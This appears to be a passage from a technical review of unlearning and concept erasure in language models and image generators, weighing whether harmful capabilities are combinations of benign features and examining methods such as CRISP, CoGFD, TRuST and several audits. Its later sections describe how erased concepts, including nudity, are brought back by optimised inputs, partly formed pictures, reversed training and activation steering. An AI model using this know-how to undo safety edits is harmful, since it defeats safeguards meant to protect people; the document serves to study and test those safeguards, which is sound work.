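This appears to support the weak version of the composition claim. The method selected at most ten features in each of thirteen layers of Llama, and training the model to suppress them removed most of the measurable hazardous knowledge and left the rest largely intact. Yet the features mostly represent ordinary medical topics. They include viral infections in mammals, the spread of infectious disease, shingles, yellow fever and the functions of immune cells in Llama, and vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic in Gemma. A medical student would need nearly all of them, although Ashuach and colleagues describe the target features as harmful biosecurity concepts. Two features in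 Gemma had labels about flowers and financial crises, but the flower feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the other on texts about poisoning and terrorism.

The method therefore found what distinguishes virology from the rest of biology, because that is the contrast in the chosen texts. Finding what distinguishes dangerous from harmless virology would require benign texts about harmless virology. The test of related knowledge has the same gap. Li and colleagues found that RMU did some of its worst damage in virology, which questions on general biology would largely miss. The fluency test comes closer, since its prompts include harmless sentences about infection and antiviral drugs. The score on that test fell by more than a third, although RMU did worse.

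The model could also produce these results without having deleted anything. The training lowers the features only on the target text and protects them elsewhere, so the model could learn to recognise this kind of text and switch the features off when it appears. The paper acknowledges that information may persist in representations spread across the model, and leaves resistance to extraction attempts for future work.

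### One French feature

A feature can be specific to a capability without containing it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French. The model still understood French, and its MMLU score held up. The paper concludes that such interventions change what a model tends to write but leave its knowledge in place.

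French is a good test because a model that knows it has learned thousands of words and many rules of grammar, which one feature could hardly contain. The feature seems to act more like a switch that selects French as the output language.

An earlier paper, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), interpreted a similar experiment differently. It ablated features specific to a language and found that the model became much worse at predicting text in that language, with far less effect on other languages. Ablating several French features together harmed French more than their separate effects would suggest. The paper took these results as the loss of a specific language capability. But it measured how well the model predicted the next word of a French text, which is very close to writing French. A model that still understood French perfectly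 but would no longer write it would also score badly.

The same ambiguity affects any hazardous feature researchers might find. If suppressing it stopped the model from writing about a dangerous subject, the feature could encode the knowledge itself or only control whether the model uses it.

CRISP goes further than the French experiment in one respect, because it brought multiple-choice scores close to chance. Answering a multiple-choice question requires recognising the right answer, which is closer to comprehension than to writing. The French study is also about a language, so its conclusion extends to hazardous facts only by analogy. It does show that when a model stops producing something, we can't infer that the knowledge is gone.

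### Why "individually benign" depends on the dictionary

Researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, and that choice affects which features it finds, and therefore which features can be called benign. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI language model, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries.

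Some entries in the larger dictionaries were new. Adding one of these to a smaller dictionary improved its reconstruction of the activations, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary half its size had no similar entry. Finding only general topics in a small dictionary therefore doesn't show that the model lacks more specific features.

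Other entries in the larger dictionaries represented the same information as the smaller ones in a different form. A broad feature may split into narrower ones, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Features may also merge. If a network uses Olah's compositional code for three colours and three shapes, six entries would match it. But training penalises active entries, so a large dictionary does better with nine, one for each coloured shape, because then only one has to be active at a time. It will contain an entry for "blue square" even though the network has only "blue" and "square". In the same way, one harmful combination could appear as several harmless features in a small dictionary and as a single harmful feature in a large one, even though the model is the same.

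The team then tried to break entries into simpler parts by training a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 entries, on the directions that a dictionary of 49,152 entries had learned. It described each direction with about four simpler ones on average. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, things German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. To check the results, the team gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked it to choose the original direction from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time.

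As with Superman and his emblem, Einstein may have something of his own that the shared parts leave out. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest may contain something specific to each item, or the second autoencoder may fit badly. It had too few entries to give each of the 49,152 items its own, so it had to describe most of them through shared parts whether or not they had anything unique. The experiment shows that features are often divisible, but it can't establish which of the weak and strong versions is correct.

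Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a problem called feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In one autoencoder, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter. Absorption lets the autoencoder use one fewer active feature, and the team proved that it improves the training score when one feature occurs only in the presence of another. They found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the number of features did not eliminate it.

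Dangerous virology is always virology, so it meets the condition for absorption. A feature for a dangerous subtopic might absorb part of the general virology feature. Suppressing the subtopic feature would then damage harmless knowledge too, which would look like entanglement in the model itself. The general feature might also fail to activate on the dangerous text, making it look more benign than it is. Nobody has shown that this happens with hazardous subjects, but it could affect methods that select features by comparing their activity on two sets of texts.

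The dictionary also leaves part of every activation unexplained. If h is the activation and ĥ the autoencoder's reconstruction, edits to features cannot touch the difference h − ĥ. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that the fidelity of the reconstruction,

1 − ‖ĥ − h‖/‖h‖,

therefore limits what an analysis of features can establish. The unexplained part can be informative. When Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier for harmful prompts on this part alone, it performed about as well as the classifier that used the features. They did not investigate why, and suggest that training may weaken the features and leave a trace of each one behind. Still, a capability could depend partly on material that never shows up as a feature at all.

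Leask and colleagues are unsure whether networks have any final list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. If no such list exists, "nothing but a combination of benign features" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the dictionary. A developer's practical question is whether some edit would remove the capability and preserve the harmless uses, which does not depend on a dictionary. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, for example, looks for such an edit without one.

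### Recognising harm

Some features concern harm itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to refuse a request. One example request was for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will write an advertisement for either product alone, but it refuses to advertise the two together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas.

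To trace the decision, the team built an approximate copy of part of the model out of 30 million features and mapped which features influenced which. Some general features were active on many kinds of harmful request. More specific features, each for a particular kind of harm or dangerous subject, fed into these general features, which in turn activated features for refusal. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining-style text, the kind used in the first and largest stage of training, contained very few refusal features. The team therefore suspects that the model learns about separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later safety training connects them to a general "harmful request" feature. They caution that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small part of what the model does.

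Features for ordinary topics can contribute to this recognition. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used borderline prompts that a small Gemma model was willing to answer, including one about a laboratory experiment. When the experimenters strengthened a feature for infectious disease, the model refused. That feature is useful in medicine, but here it also pushed the model towards treating a request as dangerous.

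This composition produces the model's ability to recognise harm, which is separate from its ability to do harm. The general feature combines many signs that a request is dangerous, but it contains no knowledge of chemistry. A model fresh from pretraining may know a good deal of dangerous chemistry and hardly ever refuse, while a small model may refuse a request it could never have carried out. Deleting the general feature would leave the model's knowledge of chemistry intact and would probably make the model less cautious. A search for features that are active on hazardous text and inactive on harmless text can easily find parts of this recognition mechanism, because it distinguishes between the two.

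Recognition can also distort measurements of knowledge. In an experiment published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model answered a set of multiple-choice questions with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent was added to each question. The model and the questions were the same, so the knowledge was still there. Low WMDP scores after unlearning, including CRISP's, are open to the same doubt. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have become more likely to treat the questions as dangerous and answer them incorrectly.

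### Toxic language and dual-use science

The features in these studies mostly concern facts and topics, but some harmful capabilities are closer to habits. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* tested whether one method can handle both dangerous knowledge and toxic language, using four open models with seven to eight billion parameters. An objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. The researchers then trained linear probes for toxicity at several layers and changed the model so that its activations on toxic text no longer pointed in the directions the probes found. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

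The directions differed a good deal from layer to layer, especially early in the network, so no single direction represents toxicity throughout. The probe the paper examines most closely also put modest weight on many of the numbers in the activation. The paper takes this to mean that toxicity is too spread out to remove by editing a few neurons. That may well be right, but it is not evidence that toxicity is a combination of many features, because under superposition even a single elementary feature usually has a direction that involves many neurons.

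The evidence that the model stores toxicity differently from facts is also partly indirect. The two objectives change different layers in different ways, so the gap in results shows that toxicity needs different treatment, but the model may not store it differently. For the claim about storage, the paper relies largely on earlier studies, which traced factual recall to particular words and layers and found that later layers produce most toxic language. These results make it unwise to assume that findings about dangerous facts apply to harmful behaviour in general.

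The hardest separation is within a single science. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* uses pairs of queries from the same field, one hazardous and one harmless, which is a much closer contrast than virology against general biology. It records the model's activations on the harmless queries and finds the directions V that capture 95% of their energy (their average squared size). It then restricts any change ΔW in a layer's weights to

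ΔW(I − VVᵀ),

which has no effect on activations that lie within the protected directions. In the last quarter of the layers the protected directions took up on average only 8% of the dimensions, which left 92% free for unlearning.

The hazardous knowledge may not lie in the free dimensions, so having many of them does not guarantee that it can be removed separately. The 8% figure also depends on the sample of 100 harmless queries. In a related measurement elsewhere in the network, the protected share rose from 4% with ten queries to 27% with 500. Capturing 99% of the energy with 500 queries took 59% of the dimensions.

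Unlearning within the free space mainly changed whether the model answered hazardous queries. On Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, compliance with these queries fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. SmolLM3-3B, which had almost never refused hazardous queries, did not start refusing them afterwards. The paper concludes that the method steers a model towards refusals it already tended to give and does not erase the underlying facts.

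Accuracy on the hazardous questions did fall substantially in IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. The paper reports that general ability declined in every configuration with a large drop in hazardous accuracy. The strong version would predict this, but there is a simpler possible explanation. The protected directions came from harmless queries in dual-use fields, so most MMLU subjects had no protection, and the edit may have damaged them even if they share nothing with hazardous knowledge. Results on the harmless queries can't show which explanation is right, because although all four models still answered at least 99% of them, the measure doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

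## Erasing harmful combinations in image generators

Researchers can only infer whether a harmful capability in a language model is a combination of harmless features. With image generators, they sometimes know in advance because the harm is defined as a combination. For example, children, drinking and wine are each acceptable in a picture, but a picture of children drinking wine depicts underage drinking. Unlike Superman, who has an emblem as well as a cape and tights, underage drinking has no distinguishing feature beyond its parts.

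Nie and colleagues call the task of getting rid of such a theme concept combination erasure. They write a combination as

m = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ,

where each c is a visual concept and ∧ means "and". A theme is a category of images, such as underage drinking, that many different combinations can express. The developer has to change the model's parameters so that it becomes much less likely to produce images of the theme, but stays nearly as good at producing images of every other theme. Children at play and wine on a table count as other themes, so the model has to keep them.

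Harmful combinations are hard to erase partly because different combinations can express the same theme, so erasing "kids drink wine" leaves "boys drink beer". There is also no standard list of risky combinations, although there are lists of risky single concepts. And because a combination is entangled with its parts, training a model away from "kids drink wine" tends to make it worse at drawing kids and wine on their own.

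The formula leaves out the relation between the parts, which the harm also depends on. A picture of a family dinner may contain a child, a glass of wine and somebody drinking, and nothing is wrong with it unless the child is drinking the wine. But this relation is harmless too, since it can equally connect a child to a glass of milk, so the harmful theme still has no part that is unique to it.

### Better models combine more

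Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, tested how readily image generators produce harmful combinations. They collected 51 pairs of concepts that are safe separately but unsafe together. A child and an arcade, for example, can suggest underage gambling. They gave ten text-to-image models 5,851 prompts that combined these pairs, and trained a classifier to judge whether each image contained both concepts and whether it was unsafe.

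Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model, produced the unsafe combination for 41% of the prompts, and the more recent FLUX.1 did so for 98%. The older model's rate was lower mainly because it drew both concepts only 49% of the time. When it did draw both, 85% of the images were unsafe. FLUX.1 drew both concepts 99% of the time, and 99% of those images were unsafe.

The strong version of the composition claim would predict this. The models became more able to produce harmful images as they got better at following instructions in general. But the prompts make the result look stronger than it is, because a language model wrote them to bring out the unsafe meaning that arises when the two concepts interact. The experiment also doesn't show that the models put the scenes together from parts, because they may have seen similar scenes in training.

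### How CoGFD works

Nie and colleagues' method, CoGFD, starts by listing the combinations of concepts that express a theme. One instance of the language model GPT-4 generates the combinations and another checks them. Given "kids drink wine", the first instance split it into kid, drink and wine, and gave "children consume wine" as an equivalent and "minor imbibes wine" as a combination that it includes. It also generated "youth drinks beverage", which would have covered harmless drinks such as lemonade. After the check, this became "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". New combinations can be used to start another round. The resulting graph records which combinations express the same theme and which concepts make up each one.

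The second stage changes the generator. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, predicting at each step how much of the current image is noise. The early steps settle the broad structure and the later ones fill in detail. CoGFD compares the model under training with a frozen copy of the original. Let D(p) be the total distance between their noise predictions for a prompt p, counted over the early steps only. Training minimises

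α exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ)),

with α set to 0.1. The first term falls as the model departs from its old behaviour on the combination, and the second rises if it departs from its old behaviour on any of the parts. Only the cross-attention layers change, which are the layers that bring the prompt into the image. The objective doesn't specify what the model should draw in place of the erased combination, so in principle it could draw a child without wine, or wine without a child.

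Most of the measurements use the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text. In a test on objects in painting styles, the score for the erased combinations fell from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for their parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. When training used the last quarter of the steps instead of the first, the combinations' score fell only to 31.0. So the early steps seem to determine which concepts appear together.

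The method needs both the equivalent combinations and the links from combinations to their parts. When Nie and colleagues left the equivalent combinations out of the graph, the score for the target combinations fell only to 27.7. Without the links, that score fell to 20.8, but the score for the parts also fell, to 25.0. With the full method, the parts survive because the training explicitly protects them.

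### What happens to the parts

A more direct test used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of common objects in many painting styles. The team chose 100 pairs, such as a cat in sketch style, and trained the model on each until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in images of that pair. They then generated other pairs and checked whether the classifier could recognise what was in them. The unaltered model scored 98.8% throughout. ESD, FMN and SalUn are ordinary erasure methods designed for single concepts.

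| | Same object, other styles: object recognised | Nothing shared: object recognised | Same style, other objects: style recognised | Nothing shared: style recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 91.4% | 42.8% | 89.1% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 90.1% | 89.7% | 96.1% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 80.2% | 41.1% | 83.0% |

SalUn removed the combination largely by erasing the style, while FMN damaged the object more than the style. ESD damaged both. CoGFD harmed the object in an erased pair hardly more than unrelated objects, a difference well within the variation between runs. It harmed the pair's style about five points more than unrelated styles.

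CoGFD changes what the model draws without trying to erase information from the activations. A model can stop drawing two things together while keeping full information about each. This is consistent with the mathematics of the two coins, where erasing "both heads" from the activations had to remove some information about the coins.

Nie and colleagues built a set of ten harmful themes with 100 combinations each, most of them about minors. They erased one combination per theme, generated 495 images from the other 99, and had people judge them. In every theme, CoGFD left far fewer inappropriate images than any of the five rival methods. In a small case study on copyright, a model with "a mouse in Disney style" erased no longer drew anything recognisable as Mickey Mouse.

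The test on the 99 other combinations is probably easier than it looks. ChatGPT wrote the test combinations and GPT-4 wrote the graph, so the two are likely to resemble each other.

### Combinations that nobody listed

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* that CoGFD protects only against the narrow set of scenarios in its graph and depends on a language model to supply them. They also describe CoGFD as retraining the entire generator, but according to Nie and colleagues it changes only the cross-attention layers.

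Their own method, TRuST, needs no graph. It finds "concept neurons", their term for individual parameters in the cross-attention layers that strongly affect how well an image matches the prompt for the unwanted concept or combination, and trains only those parameters. The set shifts as the model changes, so TRuST identifies it again after every step. For combinations, the preferred objective makes the model's noise predictions less sensitive to the chosen parameters, and a second term keeps the predictions accurate on ordinary photographs.

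After TRuST erased one combination, prompts for that combination had a CLIP score of 19.3, down from 31.3 in the original model, while other prompts scored 30.4. When it erased four at once, including "child drinking alcohol" and "drunk person driving a car", the erased combinations scored 21.1 and other prompts scored 30.7. In a direct comparison, TRuST kept the individual concepts more intact than CoGFD did, and it took 60 training steps instead of 150. These are good results for the combinations that the team chose to erase, but they don't show that TRuST covers the rest of a theme any better than a graph does.

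In a side experiment, the team switched off the 14 parameters that TRuST had identified for "dog", without any training, and the model still drew dogs. Switching off 23 parameters for Van Gogh's style removed the style but also spoiled unrelated images. So the concept of a dog was not confined to the parameters most closely tied to it, and the parameters that carried Van Gogh's style also served other purposes. Wang and colleagues tested TRuST on single concepts and found that it balanced erasing a target with preserving neighbouring concepts better than most methods, but still faced a trade-off between the two.

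Zhang and colleagues ran the more demanding test of whether erasure carries over to new combinations. They applied nine defences, including CoGFD, ESD and several other erasure methods, to SDXL, a newer version of Stable Diffusion, using some of the most common of their 51 pairs. They report that erasure helped only locally, failed on combinations it had not targeted, and could damage the generation of safe concepts.

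Zhang and colleagues also trained two detectors of unsafe images on half of the pairs, and the detectors did worse on the other half. Which combinations are offensive depends on culture and changes over time, so no developer can list them all in advance. The model still contains the parts of any unlisted combination and can still put them together.

### Objects in particular styles

A developer may want to block a single pairing of an object and a style. For example, a platform might allow pictures of a public figure but not in the style of a particular animation studio. These pairings are convenient for research because a classifier can check the object and the style separately.

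In *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) keep a running average of the model's internal features for an object in permitted styles. Training pulls the features for permitted styles towards this average and pushes those for forbidden styles away. With six styles forbidden at once, the object became unrecognisable in 87% of the images that should not have shown it. A classifier still recognised it in 89% of images in permitted styles, and recognised other objects in 86%.

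In one of that paper's comparisons, continuing to train the model on everything except the forbidden pairs did little to remove them, and the object was still recognisable about 70% of the time. The model may have retained the pairs from its earlier training, or it may have rebuilt them from the object and the style, which it was still being trained on separately. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

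*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung et al., 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to suppress pairs of an object and a style, such as dogs in cartoon style. An earlier method that used an ordinary autoencoder for this preserved only 17% of other images in the same style. Kim and colleagues added a training term that draws together the features of images with the same object and style, and separates them from those of images that share only one of the two. The new autoencoder suppressed 94% of target pairs, and preserved 93% of combinations that shared only the style and 92% of those that shared only the object. It averaged 94.5% over four measures, compared with 65.7% for the best competing method.

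The feature for "dog in cartoon style" may belong to the dictionary and not to the generator, like the "blue square" entry in a large dictionary. The labels trained the autoencoder to represent pairs, and an autoencoder can compute a pair from its parts. The extra training term also made the dictionary describe the activations less accurately, leaving 22% of their variation unexplained, compared with 17% for an ordinary one. Whether the generator already had the feature hardly matters to a developer, because a feature that controls a combination is useful either way.

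### Damage to the ability to combine

All of these methods try to preserve the model's general ability to combine concepts, which ordinary erasure of a single concept can damage by accident. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used 17 variants of existing methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then gave the models harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They used two benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, to check whether each colour was on the right object and whether the objects were in the right number and position. To test the concepts closest to the erased one, they also rewrote prompts that had produced nudity to no longer call for it.

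The table shows the share of nudity prompts on which erasure worked and the change in each score relative to the original model. GenEval results are missing for ResAlign-u.

| | Nudity erased | T2I-CompBench++ average | GenEval average | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −96.5% | −92.7% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | – | −11.4% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | +1.5% | −14.7% |
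| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −4.1% | −1.8% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −11.1% | −9.2% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | +0.9% | −2.9% |

Koma and colleagues find a trade-off between erasing a target thoroughly and preserving the model's ability to combine concepts. At the extremes, EraseDiff erased the whole target but ruined the model, while SPM did no harm on average but missed two fifths of the target. EraseDiff's failure is weak evidence about composition in particular, because its image quality collapsed. The trade-off is not inevitable, since ACE erased nearly all of the target with no average loss on T2I-CompBench++. Koma and colleagues also describe the damage as neither uniform nor inevitable.

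ACE's average hides some losses. Its score for placing objects correctly in two dimensions fell by 31%, although the original model was already bad at this, and gains elsewhere, including 9% on textures, offset the loss. ACE also lost 15% on the rewritten prompts. Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests there would be damage there, since it applies to concepts that overlap with the target and does not cover ones like bananas and dogs. UCE lost only 2% on the same prompts, but it also let through more of the nudity.

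Several methods left the model able to draw single objects but much worse at drawing two together. After ESD, the GenEval score for single objects fell by 2% and the score for pairs by 32%. After UCE, the score for single objects didn't fall, but the score for pairs fell by 24%. So the model needs a general ability to combine concepts as well as the concepts themselves, and an edit can damage that ability separately. This ability is as benign as the parts, so it doesn't count against the strong version. But it makes tests of combination erasure easier to pass for the wrong reason, because a model that can't combine anything also can't draw children drinking wine. Testing only whether the single concepts survive would miss this damage, so the tests on other pairs from UnlearnCanvas are valuable.

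### Is any of this removal?

The fair test of whether underage drinking has been removed from an image generator is to compare the edited model with one trained without any pictures of children drinking alcohol. The comparison model could still depict children, drinking and wine separately. It might also be able to combine them on request, depending on how well generators handle combinations absent from their training data. If it can, concept combination erasure has to make the edited model worse at this combination than a model that was never trained on it.

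To erase a combination without losing its parts, the model must treat the parts differently when they occur together, so something in its computation has to register that they do. In the coin example, the unit that fires for "both" did this. An erasure method for combinations in effect attaches a block to such a signal, whether the signal was already there or training created it. By this reasoning, even a perfect result for CoGFD or TRuST would be suppression. Kim and colleagues' method is clearly suppression, because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged and anyone who runs the model can remove the autoencoder.

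Suppression may still be useful if it is hard to undo, but researchers have hardly tested how hard it is to undo for combinations. Nie and colleagues tried other combinations with the same theme, but report no tests with adversarial prompts (prompts designed to defeat the erasure) or with further training. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not establish whether someone could recover the erased pairs from the model's internal representations. When Kim and colleagues reworded their prompts for pairs, the rate of successful suppression fell from 86% to 81% in a version of the autoencoder trained on less data. They tried adversarial prompts only on single objects, where the strongest reduced the rate from 95% to 50%.

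Mansi and colleagues ran the widest range of tests, but only on nudity, a single concept. Adversarial prompts that succeeded 80% to 99% of the time against the original model succeeded at most about 6% of the time against the more robust form of TRuST. Running the model at lower numerical precision made little difference. They also trained the edited model on 349 images of the erased concept for 30 steps, and the share of prompts that produced nudity rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%. That is a short test, since TRuST takes 60 to 100 steps to erase a concept. Other researchers have searched much harder for hidden traces of erased single concepts.

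None of the four papers that propose a method for erasing combinations reports trying to train an erased combination back into the model. Even if the combination returned quickly with training, that would not show that the model had retained it, because a model that had never seen the combination might generate it on the first request.

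## What remains in image generators after a concept is erased

An erased concept that comes back under testing has three possible explanations. The model may have kept the concept intact behind a block that the test bypassed. It may have lost the concept and rebuilt it from harmless parts, as a model without Superman could still draw a man in tights and a cape. Or the test may have put the concept back. Researchers have tested the erasure of many single concepts, including cats, churches, nudity and Van Gogh's style, and they often treat a concept's return as proof that the model never lost it.

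### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes where the prompt steers the picture as it forms. The prompt "church" no longer leads to a church, but the model could still draw one if something else steered it there. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards churches, but the edit has made pictures of churches so improbable that the model draws something similar instead.

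To find out which methods do which, the team erased ten kinds of object and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE directly calculates a change to the cross-attention layers. ESD trains the model to steer away from the concept, changing only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) or only the other layers (ESD-u). Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at generating the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to be better at generating it, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. RECE and STEREO also search for inputs that would revive the concept and erase those too.

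The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. For the second column, a search optimised the input to bring the concept back. For the third, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. For the fourth, the experimenters added extra noise during generation. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the model should have kept.

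| | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
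| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

Lu and colleagues classify UCE and both forms of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as destruction. Task Vector is mostly destructive, although a model erased this way could still fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. RECE and STEREO are mixed. RECE resisted a standard adversarial attack, which succeeded 7% of the time, but did badly on optimised inputs and unfinished pictures. STEREO resisted everything except the unfinished pictures.

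The images generated in place of the erased concept support the same division. As gradient ascent and Task Vector were applied more strongly, the model tended to settle on one consistent substitute, as expected if the prompt still steers generation in the same direction. ESD produced varied images, much like those a model generates without a prompt. The researchers acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

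The considerable help the model gets from an unfinished picture of a church could explain why churches returned in that test, but not why the results differed between erasure methods, since the model got the same help after each one. It finished the picture recognisably 62% of the time after UCE and only 3% after gradient ascent. Gradient ascent had also damaged the model in general, but the model could still draw unrelated concepts about half the time, so most of the loss was specific to the target. UCE therefore left something in place that gradient ascent destroyed. That could be a concept of churches, or it could be windows, towers and spires that the model can combine once it has an outline to follow.

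The destructive methods did the most harm to unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because these methods make more aggressive changes, though parts shared with the erased concept could also explain it.

In a more recent audit, *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) also gave erased models partly formed pictures. They found that even models erased with methods designed to resist adversarial prompts still reconstructed the erased concept. They point out that most methods edit the route from the text to the image, which explains why avoidance is so common. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the parts of the cross-attention layers that such methods usually change hold only 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters. The rest of the network, which generates most of the image, is unchanged.

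Their main comparison is less informative about hidden traces, because the erased objects still appeared in most images. When they erased ten kinds of object at once from SDXL, the existing methods that didn't ruin the model left the objects recognisable in 64% to 78% of ordinary images, compared with 87% before. Deng and colleagues propose a method that also edits the layers connecting one part of a picture to another, and it does far better on their audit. But they built it around the audit and used related signals to train it, so its good score is weaker evidence of removal than the same score from an independently developed method.

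### Bringing concepts back by training

Another way to test erasure is to train the model further. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects and five painting styles with ESD and UCE, then applied two kinds of light retraining. One used pictures of the erased concept, while the other reversed the direction of ESD's training and needed no such pictures. The table gives the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

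| | Original model | After erasure | Reversed training | Training on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Reversed training also restored erased styles. ESD lowered the average similarity between the images and a description of the style from 0.219 to 0.093, and reversed training raised it back to 0.217. Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts superficially and leave the underlying representations largely intact.

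The results from training on pictures are weak evidence that the concept remains after erasure. This kind of training is meant to teach image generators things they have never seen, such as a particular person's dog, so a model that had lost the concept should also be able to learn it. For styles erased with ESD, the training raised the similarity score to 0.666, three times the original model's score. The model must have learned something from the pictures, because it had not reproduced the styles that well even before erasure.

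Reversed training is better evidence, since it uses no pictures of the target. It almost exactly restored the original performance after ESD, which is hard to explain if the model had to learn to assemble each object from scratch. But the training needs a signal that points towards the concept. Liu and Zhang say this signal comes from the erased model, although it is unclear from their notation whether the original model provides it. If it does, the training puts back some of the knowledge that the test is meant to detect. They also didn't compare the erased models with one that had never been trained on images of the objects.

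### SAE-Audit

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small change to an erased model's activations can bring a concept back without changing the model's weights or prompts. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders trained on the original model. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a busy pavement, to find features that responded to the concept in the original model but less so after the erasure. They combined 30 of these features into a fixed direction, using values from the original model, and added this direction to the erased model's activations while the model generated new scenes. For comparison, they added random directions that put the same values on other features.

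The study covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods, for a total of 78 pairs. The team dropped 11 pairs because the erased model still generated the concept too often to leave enough cases to test. For seven of the concepts, the table shows how often a detector found the concept after the team added the direction. A dash marks a dropped pair.

| | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
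|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 72% | 62% | 81% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 100% | 81% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 74% | 77% | – |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% | – | 3% | 33% |
| Seurat | 94% | 55% | 78% | – | 91% | 81% |
| Van Gogh | 12% | 0% | 15% | – | – | – |
| Monet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random directions brought a concept back in at most 14% of tests, except for bicycles after SDErasure, at 44%. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if their direction brought it back at least 20 percentage points more often than the random one and passed a statistical test. Of the 28 pairs involving objects or nudity, 26 met this standard, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos did.

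The location of the edit can't fully explain whether an erased concept returns. After ESD-u, the only one of the six methods that didn't change the cross-attention layers, cats rarely returned, but bicycles returned every time and trucks 79% of the time. The result for cats alone might suggest that erasure works better when it changes the parts of the model that produce the image.

The percentages are probably too high. The team tried two ways of choosing where in the network to intervene, and the table gives the better result for each pair. One way recovered 22 of the 67 pairs and the other recovered 37, while taking the better result for each pair gives 40. The team had also looked at results on the test scenes while developing the method, and they describe the whole set as exploratory. When they fixed everything in advance and tested new scenes with cats erased by UCE, the detector found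 a cat in 7 of 48 images, or 15%, compared with 76% in the table. The random direction produced no cats, so the chosen direction still had an effect. In a pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model, the detector found the erased breed of dog in 11 of 48 images with the chosen direction and 8 of 48 with the random one.

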